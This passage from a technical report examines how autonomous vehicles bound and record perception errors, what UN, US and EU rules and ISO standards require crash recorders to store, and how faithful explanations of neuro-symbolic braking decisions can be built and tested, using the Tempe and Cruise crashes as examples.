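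Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues tested their shield with a simulated wheeled robot on a taxiway. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.5 percent made failures less likely but made the robot get stuck more often, because larger sets of possible states leave fewer actions that are safe in all of them. In a later comparison on TaxiNet by Scarbro and Mangal, a conformal shield at high confidence failed in 12.5 percent of runs, got stuck in 85.5 percent and completed 2 percent.

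The shield can also undermine the conformal guarantee. Blocking some actions changes where the robot goes, so its camera may record scenes unlike those in the calibration data. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield on and repeating the process. They leave testing this, along with a full safety guarantee, to later work.

Other researchers set limits on errors in measured quantities such as distance. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a model to turn each perception output into a set that very probably contains the true value. A quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on its pad, while one without them did not.

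Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied a similar idea to a simulated car following another vehicle. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states to estimate which true states could have produced each reading. The controller then acts on the riskiest of them. If the perceived gap is 30 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 35, the car behaves as if it were 22. Miao and colleagues proved that the car stays safe if the true state is always within the estimated range and the controller would be safe with perfect perception.

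The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with learned perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened journeys by an average of only 2.8 percent. In the remaining 12, the logs showed that the true state had fallen outside the estimated range, so the proof no longer applied.

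This is a good result for a method that leaves the perception networks unchanged, but the guarantee depends on the range containing the true state, which it did 91.2 percent of the time on test data. If the errors were evenly spread, a car that takes ten readings a second would have almost one reading a second where the true state fell outside the range. Many of these errors would do no harm, but the proof does not cover them.

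Widening the range would make such errors rarer, but it would also make the car needlessly cautious. Suppose distance estimates are off by up to 1 metre at close range and up to 8 metres far away. With a single error limit of 8 metres, a car 10 metres behind another would have to treat the gap as 2 metres. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) let the limit vary with the state of the system in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. In a simulation of a car climbing a steep hill, this gave tighter safety guarantees than earlier methods.

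A limit derived in one environment may not hold in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, check this before deployment. They first compute intervals for perception's error rates and use a model checker, a program that examines every behaviour the model allows, to find the lowest probability of safe operation. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there lie within the old intervals. The result is one probability nested inside another, such as a 90 percent probability that the system is safe in at least 95 percent of runs.

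The statement depends on how engineers combine the results for different states. Peper and colleagues consider using the lowest probability among the states, but it can be very low just because one state has little data, so they prefer the median. If the probabilities for five states are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.05, the median is 0.97, although the old intervals almost certainly fail for two of the five. If a person is close to the car in those two states, the median is badly misleading. Reporting the probability for every state, along with how much data it is based on, would avoid this.

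### The cost of exact answers

The number of possible worlds grows exponentially with the number of objects. Thirty objects with three possible classes each give 3³⁰ worlds, or about 206 trillion. If a rule considers each object separately, the program can do 30 short calculations instead. Rules about pairs of objects, such as one for a vehicle about to hit a pedestrian, link these calculations and can make this shortcut impossible. Computing an exact probability is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. *NeuPSL* (2022) notes that exact inference in ProbLog, the language on which DeepProbLog builds, takes exponential time in the worst case.

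Marra and colleagues warn against concluding that these systems cannot scale. Once a program has compiled its rules into a circuit, many calculations take time proportional to the circuit's size, though the circuit can become enormous. Other algorithms produce guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a probability, which tighten as the algorithms run. Such bounds can be enough to make a decision. With the invented costs above, slowing down is the best action for any probability between about 0.05 and 0.83, so if the bounds have narrowed to 0.40 and 0.70, the car can slow down without waiting for an exact answer.

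An approximation without such bounds needs a stated margin of error. Suppose a program estimates the probability of a hazard from 1,000 randomly drawn worlds, and the true probability is 0.001. There is a 37 percent chance that none of those worlds contains the hazard, in which case the program reports zero. A reader who does not know how many worlds were drawn could take that zero as proof that the street was safe.

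An exact calculation from wrong inputs can be what Habib and colleagues call "exactly wrong". In their traffic simulation of 5,000 episodes, a network judged whether traffic was congested, and the program predicted how much traffic would get through if a restricted lane were open to everyone. As they added sensor noise, their calibration measure for congested traffic fell from 0.985 to 0.556, and the program's underestimate of average throughput rose from 4.75 to 9.55, against a true value of 248.2. A statistical correction removed most of the error, but only for averages over many episodes in which the lane was opened or closed at random, not for individual decisions.

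A result such as 0.496 can therefore look more trustworthy than it is if the scores are badly calibrated or the symbol "pedestrian" stands for something other than a pedestrian. A person whom perception missed appears in none of the worlds unless engineers have added a random fact for an undetected pedestrian and estimated its probability from tests.

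## What regulations and standards require to be recorded

Investigators can check a perception system's label after a crash only if the data behind it was saved. Manufacturers often store more than the law requires, as Uber did in Tempe, but investigators can count only on the legal minimum. For road vehicles, that minimum mainly covers who was driving and what the vehicle did, and includes little about what the perception system detected.

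### Event flags in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver stays ready to take over. EU lawmakers intended to make it compulsory, according to the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles on EUR-Lex. Each car needs a data storage system for automated driving, which must add an entry when:

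- the driver switches the system on or off, or overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating
- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the system detects a collision, or the car's ordinary crash recorder triggers
- the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, for example because the driver has not responded to a takeover request
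- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure

Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. No entry concerns a label, a detected object or a confidence score. The closest is a takeover request whose reason is an "unplanned event". This category includes bad weather and missing lane markings, but the entry need not identify which event occurred.

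The regulation would not have applied to Uber's test car, but the Tempe crash illustrates how little such a log contains. With invented times and an invented version number, the entries might have been:

```
21:39:10   system activated                      software 4.1
21:58:46   system deactivated (driver steered)   software 4.1
21:58:46   collision detected                    software 4.1
```

The log would omit every change of label. It would also omit the emergency that the software detected 1.2 seconds before impact, because the software suppressed braking and never began an emergency manoeuvre. Entries with the same timestamp must show their order, so the log would show that the operator took the wheel before the collision, but not whether she did so 0.02 seconds before, as actually happened, or 0.9 seconds before.

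These omissions follow from the recorder's purpose. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues documents from UN vehicle negotiations, the recorder is meant to monitor overall safety and identify when the automated system was in control. The UN working party agreed that the data could also help settle liability, but that this was not the main goal. Chen and Hynd (2025) write in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of work for the UK government, that if the record confirms the automated system was driving, then in Great Britain the company authorised to put it on the road is liable, not the person on board.

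Even this short log improves on the conventional event data recorder, which, as Chen and Hynd explain, typically stores data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy an air bag. The conventional recorder may therefore not record a collision with a pedestrian.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) described them as the first global regulations of their kind. One is UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale. The other is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries can build into their own law.

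The forum has approved Regulation No. 185, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. The global regulation depends on national action. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start the process of incorporating it, and that a country that decides it cannot do so must give the forum its reasons in writing.

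Both texts require much more than the flags in Regulation No. 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the storage system must record time-stamped events, such as a departure from the conditions the driving system was designed for. When triggered by an event such as a collision, it must also record vehicle dynamics and sensor information over a period of time. An April 2026 correction, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

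The images are the most useful addition for checking a label, because they show part of the scene independently of how the perception system interpreted it. Seven seconds of recording before impact would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, which began 5.6 seconds before impact. The recording after impact may be too short, since the Cruise car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it hit the pedestrian. A camera can also miss what another sensor detects. In Tempe, Elaine Herzberg became visible in the forward video only about two seconds before impact.

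Investigators need a record of perception's labels, as well as the images, to tell some faults apart. If the images show a man in the road and the car did not brake, perception may have missed him, or it may have labelled him correctly and a rule may have failed to trigger braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February 2026 proposal on recording "detected objects" from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. The published summaries do not make clear whether the final rules require an object's class to be recorded, and none mentions a confidence score.

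The rules also set no minimum accuracy for perception. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, quotes a duty to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" the driving task, but notes that the text contains no quantitative performance requirements. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), and less on strict pass-or-fail tests. Tests of how often the label "pedestrian" is right at night would belong in the safety case, so an investigator might have to combine a company's safety case with a car's recording to judge a single label.

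Some of these requirements may change in a second phase of negotiations. A new group is due to take over the data storage rules and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Its first session is due to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026. The agenda includes remote assistance, the source of the false answer about the school bus in Austin. Japan has also asked to discuss end-to-end systems, citing limited visibility into their decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding root causes after an accident.

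End-to-end systems complicate any duty to record labels, because a network that turns pixels directly into steering commands may have no labels to store, and the group's mandate requires its proposals to be technology-neutral. Negotiators could require labels only from systems that produce them, but that would impose a stricter duty on the design that is easier to interpret and give companies a small reason to abandon it.

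### Crash reports in the United States

No US federal rule requires an automated driving system to record what it perceived. NHTSA instead requires companies to report crashes, under an order that it first issued in 2021 and has since shortened. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sets out the current version. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged during the crash or within the 30 seconds before it. A company has five days to report one if it:

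- killed someone or sent someone to hospital
- set off an air bag or required a tow truck
- involved hitting a vulnerable road user

Less serious crashes that damage property go into a monthly report, under criteria that include a threshold of $1,000.

A company that learns something new must update the fields covering the vehicle's identity, whether the system was engaged, the source of the report, injuries, damage, air bags, the vehicle's movement before the crash, which data exist, and a narrative. None of these fields is specifically about perception. A company could explain in the narrative that its software mistook a pedestrian for a bicycle, but NHTSA's description doesn't require it to.

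NHTSA wants enough information to pick out crashes for follow-up, and a short form is reasonable for that purpose. It estimates that a five-day report takes two hours to prepare, including one hour of an engineer's time. In a follow-up, the agency can require a company to answer specific questions, including questions about labels, but it cannot obtain the scores if the software has already discarded them. The order also covers only crashes, so a company does not have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything.

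California's Vehicle Code has required more since 2012. A car operating autonomously must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. The law does not mention labels, but engineers can often recompute them from the sensor data with the original software. Uber did something similar when it later ran the Tempe data through a newer version of its software. Recomputing the original labels depends on the company keeping the old software and on that software giving the same output each time it runs on the same data.

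NHTSA opened a consultation on new federal guidance in July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposed chapter covers how companies capture, report and govern data. The guidance would be voluntary, and comments are open until July 2027.

### The EU AI Act and the exemption for vehicles

Article 12 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 13 requires instructions that state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances may make it less accurate.

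Most high-risk AI systems could comply with the EU AI Act's logging rules without recording any confidence scores. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must contain the input data that led to a match and identify the people who verified the result, so the law does require a record of where the fact came from. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires the manual to give a general figure for reliability, but leaves it to the developer and to technical standards whether the log records how reliable a particular label is.

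Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, derive a stronger duty from Article 14, which requires human oversight in proportion to the risk. They argue that this makes "calibrated autonomy a legal requirement", meaning that a system should hand a decision to a person when its tested confidence is low. This would be good engineering, but Article 14 does not mention calibration. A company could also match oversight to risk by sending every decision of a certain type to a person, however confident the system is.

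The Act leaves vehicles under existing EU approval law and exempts them from most of its own provisions, including Articles 12 and 13. It does require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies its logging duty directly to many medical devices, such as a hybrid system that grades arthritis from an x-ray.

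The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Rombach and colleagues still give the August 2026 date, but it is not safe to rely on.

### Voluntary standards

Engineering standards deal with perception limits much more directly than these laws do. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because a function is inadequate for the situation, even though nothing has broken. It requires developers to identify the limitations of sensors and algorithms and the conditions that expose them, such as low sun shining into a camera. Developers must then reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The standard addresses events like the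 Cruise crash, in which investigators found no relevant fault in the hardware or software.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the choice of training and test data, the evidence that a component's remaining errors are acceptable, and monitoring after release. It does not set a maximum error rate for pedestrian detectors.

Neither document is binding in itself, though a law, a contract or an approval authority can require a company to follow it. Both also concern development more than individual decisions. Guo and colleagues criticise AI governance standards in general for this, saying they verify that risk management exists but not that a system's decisions are correct. A Dutch proposal to the UN talks, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would similarly regulate AI in vehicles through organisational processes, partly to avoid a new approval for every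 model update. This is practical when models change often, but it makes it more important to record which model version produced each label, because test results for the old model may not apply to the new one.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out why a machine acted as it did. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, aims to make transparency measurable by defining separate levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users and accident investigators. A developer can score well by making decisions traceable without showing how often the perception labels they depend on are right.

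Industry also has an agreed format for some of the missing information, including doubt about a detected object. ISO 23150 standardises the messages that sensors send to the unit that combines their data. According to ISO's description, these messages include a classification and an error estimate for each detected object. The standard covers communication inside the vehicle and does not require anything to be stored.

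### The dispute over recording more

The case for recording more is strongest when a vehicle has no driver. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary recommendation on data formats, says that the automated system "could be the only witness" of a collision. Manufacturers have several objections to recording more, some stronger than others.

The labels and scores from around a crash take up so little space that storage is a weak reason not to keep them. Suppose a car tracks 50 objects ten times a second and stores 100 bytes for each, enough for a position, a speed and a score for every class. That is 50,000 bytes a second, or 0.7 megabytes for a 14-second window. The ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency, based its protocol for analysing near misses on perception outputs because they take far less space and bandwidth than raw data. But a record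 of outputs alone contains no images to check them against.

Recording continuously at the same 50,000 bytes a second would produce about 650 gigabytes a year in a car that drives ten hours a day, before any video. Recorders therefore rely on triggers. Two industry associations, OICA and CLEPA, reasonably argue that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash in a truck and would trigger recording too often for a system that has to keep its recordings for months (GlobalAutoRegs, *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles*, 2026). In parallel talks on conventional crash recorders, governments and industry still disagreed in mid-2026 about how many times a second to record some data (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

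A recorder triggered only by crashes and emergencies omits the ordinary decisions needed to calculate how often a label is right. Saving a small random sample of normal driving would supply them. A one percent sample of the yearly total above would take about 6.5 gigabytes, though people would still have to compare the sampled labels with images.

Privacy is a more serious concern, particularly for images of people who never agreed to be filmed. UN negotiators already limit some data for this reason. A proposed amendment to a crash-recorder regulation, described by GlobalAutoRegs, excludes the vehicle's identity and location, information about users, and the date and time of the event. Draft guidance for the new driving rules, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, restricts access to the times when someone switched the system on or off. But an investigator without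 the time or place cannot look up whether it was dark or foggy, and so cannot tell which test results apply to a label. Recording the light and weather directly would avoid much of this conflict between privacy and investigation. A confidence score reveals little about anyone once it is separated from the image and location.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A long record of scores could help a competitor work out where a detector is weak, and Cruise blacked out much of the description of its perception system before publishing its crash report. Companies that build a car together can also keep secrets from each other. A UK paper on approving driving systems separately from vehicles, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Confidentiality is a good reason to restrict who may read a record but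 a weaker reason not to make one, since investigators can examine confidential data without publishing it.

Liability probably discourages companies from recording scores more than storage does. If a log shows that "pedestrian" scored 0.49 just before a car hit someone, a lawyer will argue that the software failed to act on a warning. That argument may be fair, or it may be misleading if tests have shown that objects with this score are almost never people. Without the test results, a court could easily misread the score as a 49 percent chance that the object was a person. The record could also help the manufacturer by showing that perception was correct and that another driver left no time to stop. A company that records scores voluntarily takes a legal risk that competitors can reduce by discarding theirs. A law requiring all companies to record scores would remove that advantage.

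## What a faithful hybrid explanation must contain

A faithful explanation reports what a system computed and what its decision depended on. The four-line braking log does that for the rules. But braking also depended on perception, which ranked "pedestrian" above the other classes with a score high enough to pass a threshold. An explanation of the whole system has to cover those steps too. It should also help the reader judge whether the label was right, although strict faithfulness doesn't require this.

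### What to record, and why

A faithful hybrid explanation keeps the rule derivation, which consists of the facts, the rule that ran and the action. Anyone can check this part completely, and without it investigators cannot tell a bad rule from a false label.

The explanation must record the source of each fact, including the sensor, the model version and a reference to the stored image. If a remote worker supplied the fact, the record must include the question the worker answered. If the software used a default, such as Uber's assumption that an unidentified object stays where it is, the record must state that no sensor or person observed the fact. Test results for a neural network that processes camera images do not apply to a worker's answer or to a default.

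The record should include the winning label's score and the scores of its rivals, so that a reader can tell a narrow win from a clear one. Because scores can be badly calibrated, it should also state how often labels with similar scores were correct when checked in similar conditions, and how many were checked. It should include the object's earlier labels as well, since in Tempe only the sequence of labels showed that something was wrong.

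The record should also cover what the system looked for and did not find. Engineers need a way to choose which absences to record, because a complete list would be endless. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers one, although it was designed to save computing power. The software places an imaginary object at each point of a grid on the road, runs the planner, and records where the object would change the action. It then examines only those places, and the detections the current action depends on, at high resolution. On three driving datasets, it chose the same action as high-resolution processing of the whole image about 98 percent of the time, using about a quarter of the pixels.

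A log could use the same list of places. When a car keeps its speed, the log would list the places where a person would have made it brake, and say whether the sensors covered them. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, the list is empty, because another person ahead would not change how it brakes.

Readers also need to know what the car would have done under each rival label. If the action would have been the same, doubt about the label did not matter to this decision. Baaj and Marquis describe a related form of explanation, the "even if" statement. For example, even if obj17 had scored only 0.55 for pedestrian, the car would still have braked, because 0.55 is above a threshold of 0.5.

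However, changing one object at a time can mislead. If two pedestrians are in the path, the car still brakes when either one is removed, so this test would suggest that neither mattered. Pham Cong and colleagues avoid this in their braking planner by keeping every object that would by itself justify the current action.

Finally, each line should show whether it is exact or an estimate. *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (2026) illustrates why. It describes a system that takes its explanations directly from its symbolic state, which, according to the paper, ensures that they are faithful to the system's internal reasoning. That is a fair description of the steps after the symbolic state exists. But if the whole explanation is called "faithful", a reader may assume that the word also applies to how the system arrived at that state.

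### The braking log, rewritten

The log below applies these requirements to the braking decision, with invented numbers. The scene is at night.

```
12.40 s  fact    pedestrian(obj17)                                   exact
                 source: front camera, detector 4.2, image 8813      exact
                 scores: pedestrian 0.90, bicycle 0.08, debris 0.02  exact
                 last 5 images: bicycle once, then pedestrian 4x     exact
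                 right in 78% of 1,000 checks (this score, night)    estimate, ±2.6
12.40 s  fact    in_path(obj17)                                      exact
                 source: camera position, planned route 212          exact
                 right in 94% of 1,000 checks (night)                estimate, ±1.5
12.40 s  search  other pedestrians in lane, 0 to 40 m: none found    exact
                 out of view: 31 to 36 m, behind a parked van        estimate
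                 detector misses 20% of pedestrians at night         estimate
12.41 s  rule    R1 ran with x = obj17                               exact
12.41 s  action  brake                                               exact
                 if obj17 were a bicycle or debris: keep speed (R2)  exact
                 if obj17 were not in the path: keep speed (R2)      exact
```

A line is "exact" if it matches what the software stored or what its rules imply, whether or not it is true of the street. The line pedestrian(obj17) is exact because the software asserted it, even if obj17 was a photograph.

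The four-line log contained no answer to any of these questions:

| Question | Answer from the new log |
|---|---|
| What else might obj17 have been? | Most likely a bicycle |
| How often is a label like this wrong? | About 22 times in 100 |
| Did the label change? | Yes, it was "bicycle" at first |
| Which software should engineers test? | Detector 4.2 |
| Where could the car have missed someone? | Behind the van, or anywhere in the lane at the detector's usual miss rate |
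| Did the label affect the action? | Yes, under either rival label the car would have kept its speed |

A reader can also judge the two facts together. If 22 percent of such labels and 6 percent of such positions are wrong, at least one of the two is wrong in 22 to 28 percent of cases, depending on how often both are wrong. The chance that a pedestrian was in the path is therefore between 72 and 78 percent.

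The line about rival labels shows a fault in the rules. R1 covers only pedestrians, so the car would not have slowed for a cyclist in its path. The car braked this time, but an engineer who reads that line can rewrite R1 before a cyclist gets hurt.

The log still does not show whether obj17 was a person. A photograph of a runner printed on the back of a van could produce the same label, scores and percentages. But the first source line gives the image number, so an investigator can look at that image.

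### Explaining the rules first

A busy street may contain 50 tracked objects, and most of their labels have no effect on a given decision. In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) use this fact to shorten explanations of hybrid systems. They start with the rules and find a smallest set of labels from which the decision follows. They then explain how the network arrived at those labels.

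In one example, a system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and decides whether the first is greater. It answers no, and the two leading digits are enough to explain why. A three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3, and one that starts with 1 is at least 4, so the other four digits don't matter. The explanation software finds these two digits by assuming the opposite answer and searching for the fewest digit labels that make it impossible. It then has to explain only two of the six images.

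For each of these pictures, the software looks for an abductive explanation, a set of pixels that guarantees the label. Let v be the picture, κ(v) its label and S a set of pixels. S explains the label if, for every possible picture x,

x_i = v_i for all i in S ⟹ κ(x) = κ(v)

and no smaller part of S has the same property. Marabou, a program that proves statements about neural networks, checks the condition for all values of the remaining pixels. A weaker version lets those pixels change only by a limited amount.

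The most demanding test was a puzzle in which the system labels each cell in a grid of 25 as empty, player, flag or ghost, then finds the length of the shortest route from the player to the flag that avoids the ghosts. On average, fewer than five cells mattered to the answer. The table compares explanations of this puzzle, computed on a laptop. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates how much each input contributed, without a guarantee.

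| Method | Average size, out of 10,000 pixels | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first, then formal explanation | 1,617 | 8 min 13 s |
| The same, for limited pixel changes | 1,033 | 10 min 4 s |
| Rules first, then SHAP | 1,728 | 1 s |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid system | 456 | 20 h 45 min |
| SHAP on a purely neural model | 7,038 | 5 min 14 s |

Starting with the rules cut SHAP's running time from almost 21 hours to about a second. The 456-pixel explanation was the smallest, but its pixels were scattered over all 25 cells, and Paul and colleagues judged that it made no sense. The purely neural model solved 89 percent of the test puzzles, while the hybrid system solved all of them.

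These networks were tiny. The one for the puzzle had a single layer of 128 units. The purely neural models were already too large for Marabou to explain in a reasonable time. The method also requires the network to process each input independently. A camera detector usually processes the whole image at once, so pixels outside the box around obj17 can affect its label. Paul and colleagues leave that case to later work.

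The first step is still useful for cars. To explain why the car braked, it selects pedestrian(obj17) and in_path(obj17) and ignores the other 49 objects. Explaining why a car kept its speed takes more facts, because R2 requires that no pedestrian is in the path. The explanation must show that each object is either not a pedestrian or not in the path. It also depends on perception having detected every pedestrian.

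Formal methods are gradually reaching larger networks, but the verifier, the program that checks the network, often runs out of time before settling whether a pixel matters. Older methods included every such pixel in the explanation, so the explanation for one handwritten digit covered much of the picture. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report undecided pixels separately from those where the verifier found a change that alters the answer. This made explanations useful for networks with hundreds of thousands of units. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, obtained smaller explanations in less time than an earlier method on medium-sized to large networks. But according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the verification queries behind such methods "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

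Even an unlimited verifier would not measure reliability. The photograph on the van also contains a set of pixels that guarantees the label "pedestrian".

### Heat maps and concepts

Less formal methods can handle full-sized networks. A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the label. Concept methods search the network for features that people can name. For obj17, a heat map might highlight the legs, while a concept method might report "walking" or "wheel".

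*Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes D-RISE, a heat-map method for detectors. D-RISE covers random parts of the image, runs the detector again and compares the new detections with the original one. The areas the original detection depended on most get the strongest colour.

A heat map can look convincing and still reveal nothing about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) erased what image classifiers had learned by replacing their weights with random numbers. A useful heat map should then change, but those produced by Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not. They still traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge-detection program does without any training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

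Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran similar tests on three detectors and found that the detector mattered more than the heat-map method. They gave higher scores to maps that responded more clearly to the random weights. All four methods scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, but on Faster R-CNN two scored 5 and two scored 1. Although the researchers judged these maps by eye, using 15 detections, the result suggests that engineers should test a heat-map method on the detector their car uses.

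Passing such a test shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the highlighted regions step by step and measure how quickly the network's confidence falls. The result depends on how the regions are removed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared several removal methods on a network that classifies breast scans. When they blacked out regions in the order Grad-CAM ranked them, highest first, the network's confidence averaged 0.347 over the whole test, hardly lower than the 0.355 for random order. When they made the network ignore the regions instead, the averages were 0.336 and 0.512. Black patches probably lower confidence wherever they are, because the training scans contained nothing like them.

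Heat maps may also be least faithful where a network performs worst. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examined networks that detect fakes from 20 AI generators. The better the networks recognised a generator's fakes, the more faithful their heat maps tended to be (a correlation of 0.94). If the same holds for driving, heat maps will help least with the objects a detector often gets wrong.

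Recent work on detectors has tried to reduce the computation that explanations require. *PIEDet* (2026), which notes that D-RISE is computationally demanding, describes a detector that uses prototypes to explain its own outputs. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) builds a map for each object from the detector's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the image. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, this took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object, compared with 18 to 56 seconds for D-RISE. The new maps did better than older ones in most tests that added the highlighted regions to an empty image, but the results were closer in tests that removed the regions.

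Xiang and colleagues measured all this only on correct detections, but investigators mostly need explanations of wrong ones. Although most of the maps fell on the object itself, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a well-placed map can still be unfaithful if the network relied on surroundings that usually accompany the object.

Concept methods have a different weakness. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies one of them, the sparse autoencoder, to end-to-end driving networks. It approximates the network's internal numbers x by Dz, where D contains more directions than x has entries and most entries of z are zero. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one concept. This suits networks that produce no labels, but people still have to name the directions, and a direction called "pedestrian" may respond to something else. Other methods extract readable rules from a network, but *Mechanistic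 Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that these rules often approximate the network's behaviour instead of describing the computation it performs.

Engineers can use heat maps and concepts to form hypotheses, for example that a detector recognises pedestrians partly by the stripes of a crosswalk, and then test those hypotheses on new images. Heat maps and concepts both belong in the record as estimates, but neither can replace the measured reliability, since even a perfectly faithful heat map of the van would highlight the runner.

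### Testing the explanation itself

The simplest test is to replay the decision by running the recorded software version on the stored sensor data and comparing the resulting labels, scores and action with the log. *Pylot* (2021), a research platform for self-driving software, can log both sensor data and the outputs of internal modules, and it guarantees that a replay gives the same result. If a replay on such a platform differs from the log, the log is wrong or incomplete. *Pylot* can also replace perception's output with the true state of a simulated scene, so engineers can see what the planner would have done with correct labels.

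A matching replay shows that the log is accurate, but the action may not have depended on the facts it lists. Engineers can test this by changing one label in a replay and comparing the result with the log's prediction. According to the rewritten log, the car would have kept its speed if obj17 had been a bicycle. If the car still brakes with the label changed, the decision depended on something missing from the log, such as the embeddings that the trajectory generator reads in General Motors' design. The replay has to include every module that uses the label. In Uber's software, an object's class also affected its predicted path, so changing the class only in the final rule would have given a misleading answer.

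Engineers could repeat the test on several hundred decisions and report how often predictions based on the log were right, as a measure of its faithfulness. Several papers use similar tests. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes each object from a simulated scene and measures how the car's driving changes, to judge whether a network's attention identifies the objects that affect the driving. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) looks for a minimal set of elements that, when changed together, alter the outcome of a failed run, which helps when no single change would.

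The same approach works for systems that produce written explanations. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) studies driving models that output both written reasoning and a trajectory. It notes that existing evaluations do not directly test whether the reasoning explains the trajectory. Its tests include replacing the reasoning with filler text of the same length and removing an object that the reasoning singled out. If the trajectory stays the same with filler text, the written reasoning did not determine it.

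The reliability stated in the log needs a separate test. If engineers add simulated fog to 1,000 labelled night images and the share of correct labels falls from 78 to 60 percent, the stated figure should fall by about as much. If it stays at 78 percent, the software is using test results for the wrong conditions. Harmless changes, such as a different colour for a parked van, should not change the figure. *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (2026) similarly proposes that explanations from AI in finance should change when something material changes and stay stable otherwise. Simulated fog may differ from real fog, so passing this test is weaker evidence than counts from real foggy nights.

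### Stating how exact each part is

Rombach and colleagues propose marking the parts of an explanation in a similar way. They write about language models that work within formal procedures in drug manufacturing, for instance by judging how serious a contamination is. In their view, an auditor of such a decision has three questions:

- Why did the system carry out this step now?
- What evidence did it consider, and how did it reach its judgment?
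- Did the result satisfy the formal constraints?

For the braking decision, the rule derivation answers the first question. Scores, images and heat maps help with the second, and a check that the braking command stayed within the car's limits would answer the third. Rombach and colleagues argue that no single technique covers all three. A record of the formal steps is faithful by construction, but a language model's account of its own reasons is reconstructed and may not match what it computed. They therefore suggest combining the explanations in one report with "explicit fidelity annotations", which show what the system's structure guarantees and what is only a best effort.

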